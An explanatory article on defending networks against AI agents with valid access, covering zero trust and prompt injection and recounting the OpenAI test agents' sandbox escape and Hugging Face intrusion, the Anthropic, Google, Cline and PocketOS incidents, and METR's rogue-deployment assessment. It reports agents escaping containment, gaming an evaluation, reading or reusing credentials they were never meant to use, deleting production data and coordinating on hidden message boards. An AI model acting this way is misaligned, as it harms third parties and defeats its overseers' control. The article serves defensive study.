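# Defending a network against an AI agent that is already inside: threat models, least privilege, monitoring and containment

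## What it means to be inside a network

Network security protects an organisation's computers, data and services from people who have no right to use them. Much of the effort has traditionally gone into the perimeter, the boundary controls, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, that separate an organisation's network from the outside. An insider is any actor, human or software, that already has valid access to the network. Dishonest employees and intruders who have stolen an employee's password are familiar examples, and AI agents are a newer one. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps. To be useful, it needs permissions on the systems where it works.

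An agent inside a network can do harm because an outsider has misled it or stolen its access. It can also do harm by pursuing its own task in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, models being tested got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### One request, from laptop to database

Suppose an employee in a retailer's human resources department uses her laptop to look up a colleague's record in the staff database. The database receives a stream of data from a machine. Before returning the record, the retailer's systems must determine which account the request comes from and whether that account may read the record.

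The account is her identity. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) digital identity guidelines defines an identity as the attributes that distinguish one subject from all others in a particular setting. By this definition, she has one identity at work and another at her bank, and a program can have an identity too.

To use the account she needs a credential: a password, a key on the laptop, or a token, which is a short piece of data that a login service issues and that software then presents on her behalf. (NIST uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties an identity to its password or key, and calls the password or key itself an authenticator. Everyday security writing runs the two together.)

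Authentication checks the credential. By NIST's definition, passing proves only that the claimant possesses and controls an authenticator that belongs to the account. It doesn't show what the claimant intends to do, and a thief with the account owner's password and unlocked phone will authenticate just as well as the owner does. Requiring a second proof, such as a code from the phone, makes the theft harder but doesn't change what passing proves.

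Authorisation is the separate decision about whether a given identity may do a given thing to a given resource. Her account can read staff records but perhaps not change salaries, and it should have no access to the payments system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights he handles. Both have logged in correctly, but the system allows them to do different things.

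If both checks pass, the record travels back to the laptop, usually over an encrypted connection. Encryption hides the record from eavesdroppers on the way, but not from whoever is using the account.

### What an AI agent adds

Suppose the same retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent's language model receives this message as text, together with the retailer's instructions and a list of tools. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. The model produces text that names a tool and the details to pass to it. Conventional code around the model reads that text and calls the tool, using a credential the retailer issued to the agent. The code returns the result to the model as more text, and the model produces the next step, repeating until the case is closed.

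*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an execution loop of planning, action and tool calls, backed by memory, and grades autonomy from level 0 to level 4. A level 0 system gives a single response to a single request. A level 2 system uses tools in preset ways. A level 3 system plans, acts and reviews its own results with little oversight, and the survey rates its security risk as high. A level 4 system plans and learns continuously, which the survey rates as very high risk and hard to audit. The refund agent is a level 2 system if the retailer has fixed the order of steps, but closer to level 3 if the model picks the steps, including whether to check the warehouse record before paying out.

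A model needs tools and credentials to turn its text into payments. For that reason, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, ties the level of risk directly to the privileges an organisation assigns. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Issuing refunds is arguably not such a task, because a refund agent spends the company's money based on what strangers tell it.

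The other new element is text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. Without logging in to anything, a candidate can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

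Older software had a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection. SQL is the usual language for querying databases, and an attacker types SQL commands into a field on a web page, which a carelessly written program then passes to the database as if they were its own. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for a language model. A model receives one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words in which it processes text, and predicts the next one. The retailer's instructions and the customer's complaint are in the same sequence, and nothing in the mechanism separates a command from material to work on. Developers can train a model to prefer their instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. These measures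 make a successful injection less likely, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data, and David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

He wrote that in December 2025, and the view has held up. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" the following June, according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Mick McNeil, the head of the vendor Deliverance AI, told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". McNeil also thinks the customer should answer for the failures, so he has an interest in saying this, but his statement agrees with the engineering argument.

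Security engineers have long called this danger the confused deputy problem, in which somebody tricks a program with more authority than they have into using that authority on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies are bugs that programmers can fix, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C's rule for designers is that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. For the retailer, anyone who can write to customer service might therefore be able to operate the refund tool. The payment system would receive a request from the right account, with a genuine credential, for an action that account is allowed to perform.

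### From the trusted network to zero trust

Computer scientists worked out the principles for this situation half a century ago. Saltzer and Schroeder, writing about large shared computers, saw that the biggest complication was that an "intruder" might be an otherwise legitimate user. Two of the eight design principles in their paper apply to everything that follows.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason given for it was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also shortens investigations, because if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators only need to examine the few programs that hold it. Later practice added a time limit, so that a permission expires when the task ends.

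Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers tend to be less careful. The system therefore needs a dependable way to identify where each request comes from. Designers should also distrust any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example in which an agent that sorts customer support tickets relies on stored authorisation decisions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the organisation had bought in and never properly reviewed. The stored decisions let the agent call sensitive account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time, and from there the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

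Corporate networks were mostly built to check people at the perimeter and then give them access to a broad collection of resources inside. An intruder who took over one laptop could go on to a file server, and from there to an administrator's account. Moving from one compromised system or account to others in the same network is called lateral movement. *Lateral Movement*, an entry in the catalogue of security terms from the US non-profit MITRE, describes two methods. Intruders may install their own remote-access tools, or they may use legitimate credentials with the tools already on the network, which can be stealthier. In a companion entry on AI systems, MITRE lists agents as potentially valuable targets because they commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts.

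Dissatisfaction with trusting everything inside the network grew slowly. The US Department of Defense and its information systems agency published a design called "black core" that moved security from the perimeter to individual transactions. From 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, argued that a machine's location on the network is no reason to trust it. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named the idea zero trust. In a zero trust design, being inside the network grants no access and every request is checked. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account.

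The publication compares perimeter defence to an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then join staff and aircrew in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it. The trusted area should therefore be as small as possible, with a checkpoint in front of each resource worth protecting. Designers should assume that an attacker is already on the network. A request from the office must meet the same requirements as one from a café, access to one resource must not give access to another, and each grant should cover one session with only the privileges the task needs. Access decisions should also consider circumstances such as the state of the device and whether the request fits the account's usual behaviour. The publication presents these principles as an ideal and expects most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter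 defence.

Its most useful design idea is to separate deciding from enforcing. A policy decision point rules on each request, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. The decision point has two parts: a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement point. When the employee in human resources requests access, a small program on her laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the access rules, her identity record, recent activity logs and the laptop's condition, including whether its software is up to date. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the staff database. The channel closes when she finishes, or earlier if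 the session times out or she fails a repeat login.

The drawback of this arrangement is that nothing connects without the engine and the administrator. A fault in either can halt the whole organisation, and an attacker who takes control of the administrator can open connections that the rules forbid. For AI agents, the arrangement also has an advantage that the 2020 text does not spell out. The engine makes its decisions outside the language model, so a customer's message that misleads the model does not change the rules at the gateway.

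However, the rules help only with requests that they forbid. Rose and colleagues concede that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still get at whatever the account can legitimately use. For example, an intruder with a human resources employee's credentials and laptop may still open the employee database. Their claim that zero trust prevents lateral movement is too strong for agents. An agent barred from every other system on the network may still send messages to a second agent that acts on them, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can affect the agent that trusts it. The principles of zero trust also don't extend to consumer-facing business, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on the public, whose messages the refund agent reads all day.

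Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this in a short passage on software agents that administer security systems. They warned that an attacker might trick such an agent into performing a task the attacker lacked the privileges to do. They also warned that agents often face weaker authentication requirements than people do, such as a simple key where a person would need two proofs of identity.

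When prevention fails in this way, defenders fall back on containment, which means limiting what a compromised identity can do, both by isolating it in advance and by cutting off its access afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder described a narrower version called confinement, in which a borrowed program has access to data but the system prevents it from releasing them. A language model that a retailer rents from an AI company is a borrowed program in much the same sense, but it is harder to confine because its job includes sending replies to the outside world.

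Suppose the refund agent uses its own genuine credential to request a refund of ordinary size, and the gateway approves it as designed. The only thing wrong is that a sentence in a customer's email prompted the request. What still protects an organisation when the login is valid?

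## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The best-documented case of AI agents misusing valid access began on OpenAI's research network in the spring of 2026 and ended inside Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. Both companies have an interest in how the incident is presented, but they started from separate records, and their accounts agree on the main events.

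The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must write a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. A successful exploit yields a "flag", a secret string that an automatic scorer checks. OpenAI runs tests like this to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

### The sandbox and its package server

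OpenAI ran each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a running program away from its host and the network. The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but programming work usually requires packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections. OpenAI therefore provided an internal server that fetched packages from outside and kept copies, so the agents could install what they needed without contacting the internet themselves. The server ran a commercial product called Artifactory.

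This arrangement was safe only if the package server did nothing but serve packages. Unlike the agents, the server could connect to the internet, so an agent that gained control over the server's requests could reach the internet through it. This risk is known as the confused deputy problem.

The credential for the server was a weakness too. OpenAI issued the same one to many workloads, meaning jobs running on shared computers. It was meant to let agents download packages, but it also let them write files to the server, so hundreds of separate agents could leave files where all the others could find them.

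### Notes between agents, from May

On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. The agent tried to make the package server fetch them, which failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They could do all this without a software flaw because the server checked a genuine credential and allowed what that credential permitted.

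Agents could not reach the internet until 26 May, when they used a flaw in the package server to relay requests to outside addresses. Around the same time, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI had therefore seen both behaviours involved in the later incident more than six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but its report describes no action in response.

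Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed further dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model. This model had access to the package server and the messages earlier agents had left there, and it later carried out most of the intrusion.

### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

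On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a flaw in the package server's old token-renewal feature that let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created accounts with administrator rights and installed add-ons that ran their commands on the server. Any workload holding the shared credential, which was meant only for fetching packages, could have used the same flaw to gain administrator rights.

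OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity the next day, when a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many points on a network to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

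OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym instructs models to attack things, so traffic that looked like an attack may have seemed like the test working normally. The alert came two weeks before the compromise of Hugging Face, and the agents kept control of the server for another week.

The agents lost their access to the package server because their activity overloaded it and made it unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. An intruder that generated less traffic might have kept its access longer.

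Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions containing the flaw and restricted the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to the manufacturer on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The responders of 27 June had identified the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about it or understand its significance.

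The repairs dealt with the route the agents had used, but left the sandboxes connected to a server that could contact the internet. They also did nothing about a model whose training had overlapped with weeks of successful escapes.

### Internet access from 8 July

The rebuilt server blocked three attempts to contact outside addresses on 6 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached a public website through it.

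That afternoon an agent set up a new message board, this time using folder names as messages. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this because, as Willison notes, the relevant part of the server required no login. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. It reports that more than 50 agents posted within a few hours, and about 1,200 used the board between 7 and 13 July. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, which was supposed to keep it separate from the other test-takers, but the shared server allowed them to pool credentials, techniques and partial results.

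On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, which is the clearest example in the case of a control working as intended. The agent then reached the internet by sending its requests through the package server, which the same controls permitted.

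### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from their test. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. After confirming that the accounts could upload files, it posted the credentials to the message board.

On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's software disclose confidential settings from the machine that opened it. Those settings included production credentials. The upload required no special permission because Hugging Face routinely opens strangers' datasets as part of its service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". Later that day a second flaw in the pipeline let agents run their own commands on a worker, one of the machines that process datasets.

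From there the agents moved laterally, largely by using credentials they found along the way. OpenAI says they went from the first worker to administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in under 13 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one shared credential at Hugging Face carried full administrator rights. Both companies had therefore made the mistake of sharing credentials, though losing an administrator's credential is much worse than losing one for a package server.

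The agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, staff messaging and virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection remote staff use to reach the company's internal network. They used the VPN credential to enroll an outside machine, which the source code's protections then treated as internal. They downloaded four private code repositories. By the end, agents had run code on 41 production workers, taken full control of at least one server, obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and created a privileged workload in another.

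Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that the first recovered action was on 9 July, the agents entered production on 11 July and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The total therefore includes two days of preparation outside the company and excludes any actions Hugging Face couldn't recover. Most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account as reported by Fortune (2026). The agents did not need a high success rate, because a failed attempt set them back little and another agent could immediately try something else.

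Some of Hugging Face's controls worked. One agent took temporary credentials from a worker machine and used them to read details of that machine and the job running there. Least privilege blocked its requests for wider listings of the cluster and for the cluster's stored secrets. However, other agents with different access did copy production secrets.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that its users host on the site. It also verified that its published software was clean. The agents modified one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never entered a release. They also took over an application that a customer of a third company, Modal, ran on Modal's rented computing power. Modal confirmed to OpenAI that its platform's isolation had held, so the damage was limited to that customer's container.

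The agents also showed some restraint, but no control had imposed it, so defenders cannot rely on it. Fortune reports that every destructive request they made to Hugging Face's cloud services ran in a mode that simulates the action without performing it.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own anomaly detection and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

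OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after detecting unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package server. That day, agents running a different internal model had found signing keys and code that the earlier intrusion had left in a part of the server anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators again.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The alert was accurate, but the agents worked much faster than the responders. In the five and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials, took control of the machine running the package server, and became administrators of the surrounding cluster.

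On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. A week had passed since Hugging Face cut the agents off, and nearly eight weeks since an OpenAI team first saw the message board.

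### Why the agents did it

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for answers to their test. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face described the intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym.

Reporting on METR and Redwood's inquiry, Greenblatt says that within four hours agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a general way to cheat without needing anything from Hugging Face. But they wrongly concluded from the paper describing the test that the scorer would disqualify obvious cheaters. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their recorded reasoning shows that most often they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or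 tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever answered correctly. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join in.

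Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model.

The conditions were unusual in other ways. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse cyberattack requests and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Still, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the attack that ran commands on a Hugging Face worker,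 so a commercial model without its usual safeguards could carry out at least that step.

### How far the case generalises

OpenAI describes its models' behaviour as "an outlier scenario" and attacks by groups of agents as "a credible near-term threat" to businesses. Both can be true, because a criminal could deliberately use a comparable model to attack a business even if models rarely do so when nobody has asked them to.

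SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged readers not to overstate the incident, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards, any defender would recognize the techniques, and a company that says its model broke into a partner is also advertising the model. SANS accepted that the autonomy was new but wanted independent corroboration of the rest. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, said the incident was more about containment than about the attacker. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise blames the engineering around the models more than the aims they pursued.

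SANS wrote before the August reports, which supplied some of the corroboration it wanted. METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. But their agreement with the company excluded the extent of the compromise and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Hugging Face is the better source on the damage because it had its own logs and no reason to make OpenAI's models look good.

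OpenAI's evidence supports the sceptics on how often agents behave this way. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A retailer's refund agent, running inside a commercial product on an ordinary task, is unlikely to behave like these agents.

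The containment failures carry over to other companies much more easily. Any company can issue one credential to many programs, let a helper service connect to places its users cannot, or dismiss an accurate alert because the activity seems to belong to a test. A human intruder could have exploited all of these. McKerchar is right about that, but calling the incident a "containment story" understates what the agents contributed. They found several previously unknown flaws in the package server, including new ones within days of the rebuild, so installing every available update would not have contained them.

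### The incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first review had missed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. They could reach the internet without having to escape, because environments built by an outside partner had been misconfigured.

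In the case with the most serious impact, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

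Anthropic's first account of these cases was similar to Haldar's argument. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models had believed everything was simulated. It revised that view in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, but still considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

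Google's case is less well documented. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up* (2026) dates the events to May 2026, during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company that had also been Anthropic's partner. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares the three companies' incidents and found no public technical report from Google, only statements to journalists. According to those statements, a test environment meant to be closed had a live internet connection, and Gemini treated real websites as part of the exercise. It entered the systems of three organisations, one by guessing a password and two with credentials exposed in public code repositories. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, but each time it had already logged in.

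## Describing the insider and mapping what it can reach

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each relied on a test environment being closed when it was not. A threat model is a document that records such assumptions so that somebody can check them before they fail. It lists what is worth protecting, who might do harm and with what access, and which parts of the system the defender trusts to work. Podala Narasimha (2026) drew one up in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* for agents that manage a company's servers. The assets include credentials, confidential data and the record of who did what. The trusted parts include the operating system's core and the service that issues identities. The AI model, everything it reads and any code it writes are untrusted.

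The retailer can do the same for its refund agent. The agent handles 400 tickets a day and makes about 4,000 tool calls. Its credential gives it direct access to the ticket queue where customers' messages arrive, the refund service, and a database of 200,000 customers.

### Who the insider might be

At least four different actors could misuse this access.

| Actor | What it holds | What it knows | What it is after |
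|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder running an agent on stolen credentials | The refund agent's token, or an employee's password | Little about the retailer at first; it learns by exploring | Whatever the person running it wants, such as money or customer data |
| The refund agent, steered by injected text | Its own token and tools | Its instructions, the ticket and whatever its tools return | Whatever the injected sentence asks for |
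| The refund agent, overstepping | Its own token, plus any other credential it comes across | The same, but not always which systems are off limits | A closed ticket |
| The refund agent, pursuing an aim nobody gave it | Its own token and tools | The same, possibly including signs that somebody is testing it | Something that outlasts the ticket |

Separating them is useful because a control that stops one may do nothing about another. If the retailer replaces a stolen token, the intruder loses access, but an agent misled by a customer's message will receive the new token and carry on.

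### Intruders with agents: the GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

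The operators built a framework in which Claude divided an attack into small technical jobs and passed them to other copies of itself. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude's training discourages harmful work, so the operators claimed to work for security firms and to be running defensive tests.

The group started outside the networks it attacked and became an insider once its agents had collected credentials there. Claude tried those credentials on internal databases, software repositories and logging systems to learn which credentials gave access to which systems. From the results it built a map of the network, of the kind the victims should have drawn themselves.

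Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points: before moving from scouting to attack, before using stolen credentials to go further, and before deciding which data to take. In an example database theft, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Even so, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 has since spread to every class of actor it investigated, including individuals working alone. One criminal used software to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for credentials that developers had left in the code. Those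 credentials, along with stolen tokens for code repositories, led to most of the confirmed breaches linked to that person. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned over a year, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to coordinate agents and tools, has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which is describing misuse of its own product and can see only what happens on Claude. Some outside support comes from Muncaster (2026), who reports in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* that Spain's data protection agency has recorded the country's first data breach powered by agentic AI.

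Of the four actors, this one is the most familiar to the retailer. A person with an ordinary criminal motive holds someone else's credential, and the agent does the work.

### Steered by a stranger's text: Cline

In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the problem reports filed on its public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent, which used Claude, could run commands on its host machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that this effectively let every GitHub user run commands there.

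A security researcher, Adnan Khan, noticed that a report's title could carry instructions to the agent, and told Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not deal with the warning until Khan published it on 9 February. On 17 February somebody used a Cline publishing credential to release an altered version of the company's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a blog post by grith.ai, the altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, and the attacker got the credential through a title containing injected instructions. By luck, the altered version only installed an unrelated open-source agent.

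The agent gave the attacker a starting position, though its own permissions were modest. It could read the code and write to problem reports, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything.

An attacker who injects a message may not be able to see the agent's instructions, tools or results, and may have to guess at all of them. But guessing is easy when the retailer accepts about 146,000 tickets a year, and some people are working to make it easier. Underhill (2026) reported last August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools specifically to use against AI agents.

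The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a compromised agent as an insider threat because an attacker can use its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally.

### Overstepping: PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. Nobody had attacked the agent. According to an account by the founder, Jer Crane, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It encountered a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an unrelated token it had found, which gave it authority over everything PocketOS kept with its cloud provider, Railway. One request deleted the database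 and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to the account in the AI Incident Database, the incident ended well with Railway's help.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a smaller case from November, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the settings stored on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. In both cases the agent met an obstacle during a harmless task and got around it with access that nobody had meant it to use. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fits this pattern too, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

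The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a milder example of the same tendency, in which an agent that must keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. A refund agent whose only target is closed tickets might pay every claim because that closes tickets fastest.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it did). Twenty-five cases involve some of both, and in five of the 44 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs.

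The collection does not show how often agents overstep. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, two from companies that asked for anonymity and 24 from public documents, 21 of them Anthropic's. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

### Aims that nobody gave the agent

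There is little evidence of agents pursuing their own aims apart from any task. The most direct assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning for the report. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents already did significant engineering work, as METR (2026) noted in a June progress report, so they had real access that they could misuse. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it robust.

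This is a judgement about what could happen. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months, so the reassuring half of the finding is now dated. The assessment also depended on the companies' goodwill, since any of them could have left without a public explanation. METR admits holding back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A later review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is narrower still. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

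The vocabulary is also in dispute. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, asked for policy to rest on what people had observed AI systems do, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, considers the word misleading because it treats software as a person. Moody's examples include OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, some posting under an administrator's name, and agents that invented human identities during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute.

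Moody is right at least about the wiki, because the agents there were collaborating on tasks they had been set. A practical way to distinguish an overstepping agent from one with a lasting aim is to ask whether the behaviour would stop if the task ended. An overstepping agent has no use for a stolen credential once the ticket is closed, but an agent whose aim carried over between tickets would still have a use for it, and might also behave well whenever it detected a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents may already change their behaviour during evaluations, though that alone doesn't show a lasting aim.

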